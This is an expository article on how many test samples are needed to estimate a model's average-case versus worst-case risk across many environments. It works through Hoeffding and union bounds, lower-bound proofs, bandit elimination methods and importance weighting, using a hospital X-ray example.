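# Estimating a model's worst-case and average-case risk under distribution shift: how many samples each needs

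## Risk, environments and the cost of a sample

Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. A model that detects pneumonia well on one hospital's X-rays may do worse at another hospital, where the scanners and patients differ. Evaluators therefore test in several settings and must choose whether to report the model's average performance across them or its performance in the worst one. These two numbers can differ greatly, and one can require far more tests than the other to estimate reliably. Each test consists of running the model once and scoring the result.

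Much of the vocabulary below follows *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), which treats evaluation as inference from finitely many scored answers to a claim about a whole family of tasks.

### One model, a hundred hospitals

Suppose we test a diagnostic model at 100 hospitals, keeping the model fixed throughout. Each test uses one case and produces a loss between 0 and 1, which here is 0 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a wrong one.

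An *environment* is a probability distribution over test cases, such as one hospital's patients or, for a language model, one kind of prompt. The *family* is the set of environments the evaluator makes a claim about, and m is the number of environments in it, here 100. The model's *risk* in an environment is its expected loss there, which in this example is its error rate. The expectation is also over the model's own randomness, because a language model can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. The *risk profile* is the list of all 100 risks.

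*Average-case risk* is the mean of the profile under stated weights. Weighting every hospital equally gives a different mean from weighting every patient equally. From here on, every hospital has equal weight. *Worst-case risk* is the largest entry in the profile.

Suppose the model errs on 4% of patients in 99 hospitals and on 40% in the last. Its average-case risk is 4.36% and its worst-case risk is 40%. (No paper gives the hospital figures in this section. They are plain arithmetic, or apply published inequalities to the example.)

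Some evaluators want a number in between, and *conditional value-at-risk* supplies it. CVaR at share a is the average over the worst fraction a of a population. With a = 0.1, the population of hospitals above has a worst tenth of one hospital at 40% and nine at 4%, so its CVaR is 7.6%. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev that avoids sorting the population:

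CVaR at share a = the minimum over θ of { θ + (1/a) · E[max(L − θ, 0)] }

L is the loss of a random member of the population and θ is a threshold. At θ = 4%, only the bad hospital's loss exceeds the threshold, by 36 points and with probability 0.01, so the formula again gives 4% + 10 × 0.36% = 7.6%. CVaR is the average loss at a = 1 and rises to the worst case as a decreases toward 0. Some papers define the level in the opposite direction. *Approximate Value Iteration for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2017) writes it as 1 − a, so its CVaR at level 0 is the mean.

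### What the evaluator can choose

The price of a claim depends on how the evaluator gets test cases, and papers on this subject assume quite different things.

With *environment access*, the evaluator chooses a hospital and receives a random patient from it. With *input access*, the evaluator chooses the exact test case, such as a particular X-ray or prompt. Wu and colleagues assume input access, and their evaluator also knows every environment's distribution and can choose each test based on earlier results. This is at least as strong as environment access, since someone who knows a hospital's distribution can draw patients from it by computer. It can also reduce the number of samples needed, because a case that could have come from either of two hospitals can count towards both.

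*Pool access* is the weakest kind of access. The evaluator draws random cases from one common source, each labeled with its hospital, and cannot choose which hospital each case comes from. If a hospital supplies one case in a thousand, collecting 1,000 test cases from it takes about a million draws.

### The price of an average

The evaluator also has to choose an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The estimate must lie within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The *sample complexity* is the smallest number of tests that achieves this. With ε = δ = 0.05, the estimate must be within five percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

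To estimate the average-case risk, the evaluator draws one of the 100 hospitals at random, draws a random patient from it, runs the model and records the loss. The evaluator repeats this n times and averages the losses. The expected loss of one such test is exactly the average-case risk, because each hospital has a 1/100 chance of being drawn. The evaluator therefore estimates a single mean and uses the hospitals only to choose patients.

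How fast does an average of n losses settle down? Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives an answer for any independent quantities with known limits. In the two-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states, and for losses between 0 and 1, it reads

P( |average of n losses − true mean| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Rigollet and Hütter (2023) give the full proof, which is short, in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. A quantity X confined to [0, 1] has variance at most 1/4, and they use this to show that the expectation of exp(s(X − E[X])) is at most exp(s²/8) for every number s. Because the n tests are independent, these factors multiply. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level) then bounds the chance that the average exceeds its expectation by ε. The bound is tightest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The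 same bound holds for falling short by ε, so the two-sided bound has a 2 in front.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At ε = δ = 0.05 this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests. The formula doesn't depend on m, so an evaluator needs 738 tests whether there are ten hospitals or ten million. The count is more sensitive to the accuracy ε than to δ. Halving ε to 0.025 raises it to 2,952, while cutting δ tenfold to 0.005 raises it only to 1,199.

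In general, no method can avoid the 1/ε² growth in sample size. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) calls Ω(B²/ε²) the standard lower bound for estimating a mean, where B is the size of the largest loss (1 here) and Ω means "at least a constant times". But particular models can need fewer samples. As Rigollet and Hütter point out, the variance does not appear in Hoeffding's inequality, so its figure of 738 allows for the variance of a coin flip, 0.25. A model that errs on 2% of cases has a variance of about 0.02.

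The bound is wasteful because it is *agnostic*, meaning that it holds for every model without assuming the model is accurate or well behaved. The same 738 tests suffice for an excellent model, a coin flip, and a model deliberately built to fail on particular patients. If the evaluator can assume that the model either never errs or errs on at least 5% of cases, 59 tests are enough to decide between the two at δ = 0.05, because a model with a 5% error rate has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59.

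The term "agnostic" comes from learning theory, where *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for guarantees that hold without assumptions about nature. According to *Noise in Classification* (2020), agnostic learning can need about 1/ε times as much data as learning under the assumption that some available classifier makes no mistakes. Learning a classifier is a different problem from testing an existing one, but the gap in sample size is similar.

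### The price of the whole profile

The 738 tests come to about seven per hospital, which is too few to reveal much about any one hospital, and estimating the worst case from them is misleading. If a model had a risk of exactly 4% at each of 100 hospitals and was tested seven times at each, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one hospital showed two or more errors, an apparent error rate of 29% or higher. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model performs much worse at that hospital than elsewhere.

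So each hospital needs enough tests of its own, and 738 each may not be enough. With that many, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that each estimate has at most a 5% chance of being off by more than ε. If the 100 estimates failed that often, independently, the probability that at least one was off by more than ε would be above 99%.

The standard repair is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. It needs no independence. The evaluator therefore gives each hospital a failure allowance of δ/m instead of δ, so that the m allowances add up to δ. Hoeffding's inequality then asks for

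n per environment = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With m = 100 hospitals and ε = δ = 0.05, the protocol requires 8.294/0.005, or 1,659, tests per hospital and 165,900 in all. Wu and colleagues give the same protocol as their baseline, with the total number of tests on the order of m·log(m/δ)/ε².

The number of environments thus increases the required sample size in two ways. Inside the logarithm, it raises the number of samples per hospital from 738 to 1,659. Multiplying by the 100 hospitals accounts for most of the increase. Together, these effects mean the full profile needs about 225 times as many samples as the average.

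Estimating the profile also gives an estimate of the worst-case risk. If every estimated risk is within ε of the truth, the largest estimate is within ε of the largest risk. So 165,900 tests are enough to estimate the worst-case risk of any model over any 100 environments, provided the evaluator can sample from each.

### How to prove that no method does better

Both 738 and 165,900 are *upper bounds*, meaning that some method succeeds with that many samples. A *lower bound* is a number of samples that every method needs. Proving one looks harder, since the proof has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet. The usual approach is to find two models that produce nearly the same data but have different right answers.

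If model A errs on slightly more than 55% of patients at a single hospital and model B on slightly less than 45%, their risks differ by more than 2ε for ε = 0.05, so no estimate can be within ε of both. An evaluator who can estimate risk to within ε can therefore tell the models apart by answering "A" when the estimate is above 50% and "B" otherwise. So if n tests are too few to tell A from B, no method can estimate the risk to within ε from n tests.

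The *total variation distance*, TV, measures how much two data distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Any rule the evaluator uses to decide between A and B has an error probability of at least ½(1 − TV) for at least one of them. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) starts from this standard fact to derive lower bounds.

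TV is awkward to compute for a long run of tests, so proofs usually go through the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) · ln( P(z)/Q(z) )

The *density ratio* P(z)/Q(z) is how many times more likely the result z is under P than under Q. KL is the average of the logarithm of this ratio when the results come from P. It is not symmetric in P and Q. Rigollet and Hütter prove that KL adds up over independent tests, so n tests have n times the divergence of one.

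The KL divergence between A and B is about 0.02 per test. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* also gives the bound 1 − TV ≥ ½·exp(−KL). With n tests, any method therefore has an error probability of at least ¼·exp(−0.02n), which stays above 5% until n reaches about 80.

Wu and colleagues give a version of the bound that also covers an evaluator who watches the results come in and stops once the answer looks clear. The expected number of tests, times the divergence of one test, must be at least the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − δ and one that does so with probability δ. For A and B, this gives a lower bound of about 132 tests, which is tighter than 80 but still well below Hoeffding's 738. The constants are loose, but the lower bound grows as 1/ε², as Hoeffding's count does, because the divergence of one test is close to 8ε².

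KL suits the comparison of two models. For the comparison of two environments, a second measure turns out to be more useful, the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared):

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(z) · ( P(z)/Q(z) − 1 )²

The χ² divergence, χ²(P‖Q), is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1 when the cases come from Q. Suppose half the patients in hospital P are children, compared with a tenth in hospital Q. The density ratio is 5 for children and 0.56 for adults, so χ²(P‖Q) is 1.78, while KL(P‖Q) is only 0.51. Squaring makes χ² especially sensitive to cases that are common in P and rare in Q. Those cases matter when an evaluator uses Q's patients to learn about P, because the few children in the sample have to represent half of P's patients.

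Estimating the average risk takes 738 tests, regardless of the number of hospitals, while estimating the full profile takes 165,900 tests for a hundred hospitals. The worst-case risk is a single number, like the average, but it depends on every entry in the profile. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests it needs grows in proportion to m when the environments have nothing in common. Real hospitals usually have a good deal in common, so it remains to determine where the worst case falls between 738 and 165,900 tests, and what that depends on.

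## Environments that have nothing in common

Two environments have nothing in common when no test case can occur in both. This is true of hospitals that each print their own name in the corner of every X-ray. Even if their patients are alike, no image from one hospital could have come from another, and a model that reads the name can behave differently at each. An evaluator who assumes nothing about the model therefore learns nothing about its performance at one hospital from tests at another.

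(The hospital figures are again calculations for the example, not results from a paper.)

### The lower bound for the full profile

Wu and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that some families of m environments need on the order of m/ε² tests. Each environment in their family contains a single input, whose correct answer is 0. The model's risk in an environment is the probability that it answers 1. They flip a fair coin for each environment and set the risk to ½ + 2ε for heads and ½ − 2ε for tails, which is 60% or 40% when ε = 0.05.

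The two values are 4ε apart, so an evaluator can tell how the coin fell from an estimate within ε of the truth. Estimating the whole profile therefore means determining all m coin flips, and because the flips are independent, tests in one environment don't help with another. With n tests in total, at least one environment receives n/m or fewer on average. Telling the two error rates apart (60% and 40% when ε = 0.05, for example) takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, so n has to be on the order of m/ε².

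Here it doesn't help the evaluator to know every environment's distribution or to choose each test based on earlier results, because the only unknown is the model.

In one-input environments, all the uncertainty comes from the model's own randomness, but a deterministic model can be just as hard to evaluate when each environment has many inputs. Suppose each hospital has a million possible patients and the model errs on either 60% or 40% of them, scattered at random. The results of a few hundred tests at one hospital would then look like coin flips.

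The figure of 1/ε² comes from the sequential inequality of the previous section, which is Lemma B.1 in the paper:

E[number of tests] · KL(P‖Q) ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ)

Here kl(a, b) is the divergence between a coin with heads probability a and one with heads probability b. The proof of the inequality uses a running total of the logarithm of the density ratio when the results come from P. Each test adds KL(P‖Q) to the total on average. By Wald's identity, the expected total when testing stops is KL(P‖Q) times the expected number of tests, even if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. This expected total is the divergence between the distributions of the whole test record under P and Q. A verdict computed from the record cannot have a larger divergence than the record, and a verdict that is right 95% of the time under both P and Q has a divergence of at least 2.65.

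For risks of 60% and 40%, the divergence per test is 0.081, which gives 33 tests per environment. The argument also works with the closer pair from the previous section, 45% and just above 55%, which gives 132 tests per environment.

### The same bound for the worst case alone

Wu and colleagues say in their Remark 3.3 that the bound of m/ε² samples still holds when an evaluator wants only the worst-case risk. They reason that any environment could be the worst one, so finding the maximum means solving the same m estimation problems.

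The conclusion is right, but the random model of Proposition 3.1 doesn't prove it. With 100 environments, at least one coin lands heads except with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The maximum is then 60%, so an evaluator who writes down "60%" without running the model is almost certain to be correct. At δ = 0.05, even five environments are enough, because the chance of five tails in a row is about 3%.

That evaluator would be wrong about a model with a 40% risk in every environment, and the guarantee has to cover every model. The random construction almost never produces such a model, so a proof has to start from one instead. Wu and colleagues do not give the following repair, but it needs little beyond their Lemma B.1.

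Suppose a base model has a risk of 45% at all 100 hospitals, and 100 alternatives are each identical to it except at one hospital, where the alternative's risk is just above 55%. The worst-case risk is 45% for the base model and above 55% for every alternative. An evaluator who can estimate worst-case risk to within five points can therefore tell the base model from any alternative by checking whether the estimate is above 50%.

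The base model and the alternative that is bad at hospital 7 behave identically at the other 99 hospitals, so tests there add nothing to the divergence between them. All 2.65 units have to come from hospital 7, so the expected number of tests there must be at least 132 when the evaluator is testing the base model. The same holds for every other hospital. These expectations all concern the same base model, so they add up, and the evaluator needs about 13,200 tests in total.

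The average-case risks of these models are almost equal, at 45% for the base model and about 45.1% for each alternative. An evaluator who only needs to estimate the average to within five points does not have to tell them apart. Detecting the 0.1-point difference by sampling hospitals at random would require an accuracy of 0.05 points, which takes about 7.4 million tests by Hoeffding's inequality.

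Proofs of this kind predate language model evaluation. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a player faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. *Best-arm identification* is the task of finding an arm whose rate is within ε of the highest. If an error counts as a payout, this becomes the search for the worst hospital. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) compares one base case with m alternatives and proves that the expected number of trials must be at least on the order of m·log(1/δ)/ε². Its base case also has one arm slightly better than the rest, so that the player has a single right arm to name.

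Their constants are very loose. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, their theorem requires fewer than six trials per arm, while the sequential inequality requires more than 300. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) contains inequalities closely related to the sequential one, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

### What elimination saves

The factor m is therefore unavoidable, but the logarithm of m may not be. It comes from the union bound, which raised the number of samples per hospital from 738 to 1,659 so that all 100 estimates would be right at once. Estimating the worst-case risk requires an accurate estimate for only one hospital, plus enough evidence that the others are no worse.

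Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, give two algorithms that use this freedom. In *Successive Elimination*, the evaluator tests every remaining hospital once per round. After round t, the evaluator computes a margin

α = √( ln(c·m·t²/δ) / t )

where c is a constant greater than 4, and drops every hospital whose observed error rate is at least 2α below the highest one. The t² inside the logarithm allows for checking after every round. With probability at least 1 − δ, all observed rates stay within α of the true risks throughout, so the evaluator never drops the worst hospital.

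A hospital whose risk is Δ below the maximum drops out after on the order of ln(m/(δΔ))/Δ² tests, so hospitals far below the maximum need few tests. If two hospitals tie for worst, neither ever drops out, so Even-Dar and colleagues also describe a version that stops once the remaining hospitals have had enough tests for accuracy ε.

How much could this save in the example with 99 hospitals at 4% and one at 40%? A simple two-stage plan gives an idea:

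1. Test each hospital 555 times. With probability at least 97.5%, every observed rate is within nine points of the truth. Drop every hospital that is at least 18 points below the highest.
2. Bring every remaining hospital up to 1,798 tests, which is enough for accuracy ε with the other 2.5% of the failure allowance. Report the highest observed rate.

In the first stage, the measured risk is below 13% at each of the 99 good hospitals and above 31% at the bad one, so only the bad hospital remains. The evaluator runs 56,743 tests in total, about a third of the 165,900 in the flat protocol, which tests every hospital 1,659 times. If all 100 hospitals had the same risk, the evaluator would probably eliminate none of them and would need 179,800 tests, 8% more than the flat protocol.

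Successive Elimination still has a log m in its cost when all the risks are close together. Even-Dar and colleagues remove it with *Median Elimination*:

1. Set ε′ = ε/4 and δ′ = δ/2.
2. Test every remaining hospital 4·ln(3/δ′)/ε′² times.
3. Drop every hospital whose observed error rate is below the median.
4. Multiply ε′ by 3/4, halve δ′, and return to step 2 until one hospital remains.

The evaluator may drop the worst hospital along the way, but in any given round, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the highest risk among the remaining hospitals falls by at most ε′.

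To see why, call a hospital "safe" if its risk is more than ε′ below the highest. The highest risk can fall by more than ε′ only if all the survivors are safe, which means about half the hospitals were safe and looked worse than the worst one. The worst hospital looks better than it is by ε′/2 or more with probability at most δ′/3. Otherwise, each safe hospital looks worse than the worst one with probability at most δ′/3. By Markov's inequality, the chance that half of them do is at most 2δ′/3.

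The losses in accuracy over all rounds add up to at most ε, because ε/4 · (1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + …) = ε. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ. Each round has half as many hospitals as the one before, and each hospital needs about 16/9 times as many tests, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. Each round therefore uses about 8/9 as many tests as the one before, and the total is a constant multiple of m·log(1/δ)/ε². This matches the lower bound of Mannor and Tsitsiklis. The evaluator can also estimate the worst-case risk itself by running fresh tests at the last hospital, and the number of these tests doesn't depend on m.

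A union bound over the hospitals is unnecessary because false alarms do little harm. If a good hospital looks bad in one round, it stays for the next round and gets more tests.

Unlike the worst-case estimate, the profile is wrong if even one entry is wrong. If the evaluator judges each hospital from its own tests and wants all 100 verdicts to be right with 95% probability, each verdict can have an error probability of only about 0.05%. The sequential inequality then gives 377 tests per hospital instead of 132. The total number of tests therefore grows as m·log(m/δ)/ε² for the profile and as m·log(1/δ)/ε² for the worst case.

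With the published constants, however, Median Elimination is impractical for 100 hospitals. At ε = δ = 0.05, the first round alone takes 122,560 tests per hospital, or 12.3 million in all, which is 74 times as many as the flat protocol needs. The flat protocol's tests per hospital grow only logarithmically with m, so it needs fewer tests than Median Elimination until m has more than 5,000 digits. With a realistic number of hospitals, the useful savings come from large gaps between the hospitals' risks, as in the two-stage plan.

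### When every test comes back clean

When a model makes no errors in testing, the evaluator may want to claim that no hospital has a risk above 5%. The previous section showed that 59 error-free tests rule out a risk that high at a single hospital with 95% confidence.

For 100 hospitals, the cautious approach is to apply the union bound again and give each hospital a failure allowance of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. A hospital with a risk above 5% passes all n tests with probability below 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.0005 at n = 149. Each hospital therefore needs 149 clean tests, for a total of 14,900.

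Far fewer tests are needed if each one uses a random hospital and a random patient from it. If even one of the 100 hospitals has a risk above 5%, the average-case risk is above 5%/100, or 0.05%, whatever the risks at the other 99. Each test then has more than a 0.05% chance of producing an error, so the probability that 5,990 tests produce no errors is below 0.9995⁵⁹⁹⁰, which is just under 5%. Observing no errors in 5,990 tests is therefore enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above 5% at any hospital.

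This is consistent with the earlier result that detecting one bad hospital from an average takes millions of tests, because the variance differs. In the earlier case, the model errs on nearly half of all patients, so a rise of 0.1 points in the average is hard to distinguish from random variation. If the model otherwise never errs, that variation is absent and a single error is enough to block the claim.

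The second approach would need fewer tests even without random spreading. An evaluator who runs exactly 59 tests at each hospital, or 5,900 in total, can make the same claim. The claim is false only if some hospital is bad, and the evaluator makes it only if that hospital passes all 59 of its tests, which has a probability below 5%. The union bound is unnecessary here, but it is needed when the evaluator issues 100 separate certificates and wants all of them to be sound even if some hospitals fail. If all 100 hospitals were bad, about five would still pass their 59 tests and be wrongly certified.

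No method can use many fewer than 5,900 tests. A method that always approves a perfect model needs at least 58.4 tests per hospital, by the argument with one base model and 100 alternatives. The number of tests still grows in proportion to m, but as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The saving applies only to models that are close to perfect. A model with a risk of 0.1% at every hospital is far better than the claim requires, but it has only a 0.3% chance of completing 5,900 tests without an error. An evaluator who expects occasional errors needs a rule that tolerates them, which requires more tests.

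### Why the largest observed risk is too high

Once errors do appear, the obvious estimate of the worst-case risk is the highest observed error rate. It is usually too high.

Suppose the true risk is 10% at all 100 hospitals and the evaluator runs 100 tests at each. On average, the evaluator sees ten errors per hospital, with a standard deviation of three. Some hospitals will have more errors by chance, and the evaluator picks the one with the most. Its observed rate averages about 18%, and is at least 16% in 98 of every 100 repetitions. The average over all hospitals has no such bias, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. With 1,659 tests per hospital, the highest observed rate overstates the risk by just under two points instead of eight.

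One remedy is to retest the hospital that looked worst, using new patients. The new result is an unbiased estimate of that hospital's risk, which in this example is the correct 10%. But if the evaluator picked the wrong hospital, the retest can underestimate the maximum risk. Suppose one hospital has a true risk of 15% and the other 99 have 10%. After 100 tests each, the truly worst hospital has the highest measured risk only about one time in five. Otherwise, the evaluator retests a hospital with a 10% risk, and the result is on average five percentage points below the maximum.

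Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) recall in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* that no unbiased estimator exists for the smallest of several means, and that reducing the bias can increase the variance. The same is true of the worst-case risk, which is the largest of several mean losses, because negating every loss turns the largest mean into the smallest.

The evaluator can still use the direction of the bias to reduce the number of tests. The highest observed rate can be too high because of an overestimate at any of the 100 hospitals, but it can be too low only if the worst hospital's rate is underestimated. Overestimates are therefore the greater risk, and the evaluator can allow more room for them by subtracting one percentage point from the highest observed rate. The result is within five points of the truth unless some hospital's observed rate is at least six points too high or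 the worst hospital's is at least four points too low. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,153 tests per hospital keep the combined probability of these events below 5%. The total of 115,300 tests is 30% less than the flat protocol requires, without eliminating any hospitals.

### One bad hospital or none

Evaluators often need to know only whether the risk at any hospital is above a fixed limit, such as 20%, not the exact worst-case risk. The number of samples they need then depends heavily on whether any hospital is above the limit.

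Kaufmann and colleagues give a lower bound for each case. Write d(r, L) for the KL divergence between a coin with probability r and one with probability L. In terms of risks and a limit L, the expected number of tests must be at least

- kl(δ, 1 − δ) / d(highest risk, L) if some hospital is above the limit
- kl(δ, 1 − δ) · Σ 1/d(risk of hospital i, L), summed over all hospitals, if none is

In the example with one hospital at 40%, the divergence from the 20% limit is 0.105, and the bound is about 25 tests. If instead all 100 hospitals have a risk of 4%, each has a divergence of 0.111 and needs about 24 tests, so the bound is about 2,400 tests.

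The asymmetry arises because the two verdicts require different evidence. To show that some hospital's risk is above the limit, the evaluator needs convincing evidence from only one hospital, whatever the risks at the other 99. To show that none is above it, the evaluator must test all 100, because tests at one hospital can't rule out a problem at another. With a limit of 55% and all risks at 45%, the sum gives the same 13,200 tests as the repaired proof for the worst case.

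Most of the tests needed to show that every hospital's risk is below 20% go to the hospitals near that limit. A hospital with a risk of 15% needs about 316 tests, 13 times as many as one with a risk of 4%.

The figure of 25 tests is too optimistic in practice, because it assumes the evaluator already knows which hospital is the bad one. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that any method that treats the hospitals alike must test all of them to some extent, but their bound on the number of extra tests is very weak. For 100 hospitals, it is uninformative unless δ is below about one in two million. They leave improving the bound as an open question.

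A result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis gives a better idea of the search cost. Suppose the evaluator knows the complete list of risks but not which hospital has which. The expected number of tests to find the worst hospital, to within ε, is then on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε². The search still costs something for every hospital, but the high confidence is necessary only once, for the candidate the search turns up. An evaluator who doesn't know the list has to be confident about every hospital, which multiplies m by log(1/δ). (In a remark, Even-Dar and colleagues quote the smaller figure as if it held in general. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove it only for a known list.)

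The evaluator must choose which hospital to test next without knowing whether any hospital's risk is above the limit. Kaufmann and colleagues show that two standard rules each suit only one of the two cases. *Thompson sampling* draws a plausible risk for each hospital from the evaluator's current beliefs and tests the hospital with the highest draw. It concentrates on the worst hospital, which is right if that hospital is above the limit and wrong if none is. The other rule always tests the hospital whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. It works well when no hospital is above the limit, but when one is, it tests the others too often.

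Kaufmann and colleagues propose *Murphy Sampling*, which changes one step of Thompson sampling. The evaluator draws a plausible list of 100 risks, redraws it until at least one hospital is above the limit, and then tests the worst hospital in that list. If hospital 7 is bad, it is the worst in most of the accepted lists, so the tests concentrate there. If no hospital is bad, the worst in each accepted list tends to be one that the tests have not yet shown to be below the limit, so the tests spread out in the proportions that the lower bound requires. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that with a suitable stopping rule this is optimal in both cases as δ approaches zero. It also worked best in their experiments, which used moderate values of δ.

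### Dividing a fixed budget

Evaluators with a fixed budget of T tests face a different problem. They want to divide the tests among hospitals so that the largest uncertainty in the risk profile is as small as possible. *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2026) measures the uncertainty at hospital i by σᵢ²/nᵢ, where σᵢ² is the variance of the loss there and nᵢ is the number of tests. This ratio is proportional to the squared width of a confidence interval.

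The best division gives each hospital tests in proportion to its variance. Every hospital's estimate then has the same variance, Σσᵢ²/T. In the running example, the variance is 0.0384 at a hospital with a 4% risk and 0.24 at the one with a 40% risk. Out of 10,000 tests, the bad hospital should get 594 and each of the others 95, which makes the standard error two percentage points at every hospital. With an even split of 100 tests each, the standard error at the bad hospital is 4.9 points, and reducing it to two would take about 59,400 evenly split tests.

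For 0/1 losses and risks below 50%, the variance rises with the risk, so this division also favors the hospitals that matter for the worst case. But an evaluator who wants only the maximum risk can stop testing the low-risk hospitals early, while one who wants equally accurate estimates for every hospital has to keep testing them all.

The evaluator has to estimate the variances from the same tests. Existing algorithms exceed the ideal by at most a fraction on the order of √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors. For 100 hospitals and 10,000 tests, √(m/T) is 10%, before constants. Aznag and colleagues prove the first general lower bound on this excess, for any class of loss distributions with finite variance. The bound depends on the budget, on how unevenly the variance is spread over the hospitals, and on how easily a small change in variance can be detected from the data. In many settings it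 is close to what existing algorithms achieve, but a gap remains when the variances are very unequal.

According to their bound, the learning problem is hardest when all the variances are about equal. Splitting the budget evenly is then already optimal, so adaptive testing can't improve on it. If every hospital also has a risk near 50%, as in the lower-bound proofs, each variance is close to its maximum of 1/4 and the uncertainty is about m/(4T). Keeping the uncertainty fixed then requires a budget proportional to the number of hospitals.

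## Environments that share test inputs

In the previous section, no X-ray could have come from two hospitals, so every hospital needed its own tests. But real hospitals see many of the same kinds of patients. If an X-ray could have come from either of two hospitals, running the model on it once gives evidence about both. The number of tests saved depends on how much the hospitals' patient distributions overlap, which Wu and colleagues measure with a single number, the *χ²-radius*.

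(The hospital figures are again calculations for the example, not results from a paper.)

### One sample for two hospitals

In the first section's example, children make up half the patients at hospital P and a tenth at hospital Q. If the hospitals differ in nothing else, an evaluator who tests 300 children and 700 adults can use the same 1,000 tests to estimate the model's risk at each hospital.

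Suppose the model errs on 30 of the children and 14 of the adults. For hospital P, the evaluator multiplies each child's loss by the density ratio 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and each adult's loss by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. The weighted losses add up to 60, so the estimated risk is 6%. For hospital Q, the ratios are 0.33 and 1.29, so the weighted losses total 28 and the estimated risk is 2.8%.

This method is *importance weighting*. It gives the right answer on average for any sampling distribution q that can produce every case the hospital can, because

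Σ q(z) · ( p(z)/q(z) ) · loss(z) = Σ p(z) · loss(z)

The choice of q affects the noise. The variance of a weighted loss is at most the mean square of the density ratio, which equals 1 + χ²(p‖q). If the evaluator tested only Q's patients, the mean square for hospital P would be 2.78. If 30% of the tested patients are children, it is 1.19 for both hospitals. No other mix lowers both values, since testing more children would help P and hurt Q.

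The χ²-radius V of a family is the best value an evaluator can reach in this way:

V = the minimum over q of the largest χ²(pᵢ‖q) over all environments i

Here V is 0.19. V ranges from 0, when all the environments are identical, to m − 1, when no two share any test inputs. It can't exceed m − 1 because an equal mixture of all m environments keeps every density ratio at or below m. So 1 + V works as an effective number of environments, between 1 and m.

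Finding the best q can be difficult, but Wu and colleagues list some simple upper bounds on V. One is that 1 + V is at most the number of distinct test cases. By the same reasoning, if hospitals differ only in their mix of 20 patient types, 1 + V is at most 20, even for a million hospitals. Another is that 1 + V is at most the *Shtarkov sum*, which takes the highest probability that any environment gives each test case and adds these up over all cases. For hospitals P and Q, the sum is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while the true value of 1 + V is 1.19.

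### Estimating every risk from one sample

Theorem 3.4 of Wu and colleagues states that an evaluator can estimate the full risk profile with a number of tests on the order of

(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

The protocol has four steps:

1. Draw n test cases from the best distribution q and run the model once on each.
2. For each environment, multiply every loss by that environment's density ratio.
3. Split the weighted losses into equal batches and average each batch.
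4. Report the median of the batch averages as the environment's risk.

Steps 3 and 4 compute the *median of means*. They replace the plain average because a weighted loss can be as large as the largest density ratio, which makes Hoeffding's inequality very weak or useless. The evaluator knows only that the variance is at most 1 + V, but this is enough to use *Chebyshev's inequality*. By that inequality, the average of s independent values with variance σ² differs from their expected value by more than ε with probability at most σ²/(sε²).

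This probability falls only in proportion to 1/s, while Hoeffding's falls exponentially. With 100 hospitals and δ = 0.05, each hospital is allowed a failure probability of 0.0005. For ε = 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality would then require 800,000 · (1 + V) tests for a plain average.

Taking the median of batch averages requires far fewer tests. The average of a batch of 8(1 + V)/ε² tests, or 3,200 · (1 + V), is off by more than ε with probability at most 1/8. With 13 batches, the median can be off by more than ε only if at least seven of the averages are, which has a probability of about 0.0004. The total is 41,600 · (1 + V) tests, about a nineteenth of what the plain average needs. The number of batches grows with log(m/δ), which explains the logarithm in the theorem.

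All the estimates use the same n runs of the model, with different weights. Adding a hospital to the family therefore raises the number of runs needed only through the logarithm, unless the new hospital also increases V.

### A shared core

Suppose each of m hospitals draws a share 1 − β of its patients from a common core, and the remaining share β from its own block of patients, who occur nowhere else. If the evaluator takes a share c of the test cases from the core and splits the rest evenly among the blocks, the mean square density ratio is the same for every hospital:

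(1 − β)²/c + β²m/(1 − c)

This is smallest when the core and the blocks receive test cases in the proportion 1 − β to β√m, which gives

1 + V = ( (1 − β) + β√m )²

For 100 hospitals and ε = δ = 0.05, this works out as follows.

| Share of patients in the hospital's own block (β) | 1 + V | Mean square ratio when sampling a random patient at a random hospital | Tests for the full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
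| 0.1 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 5,990 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50.5 | about 50,200 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 165,900 |

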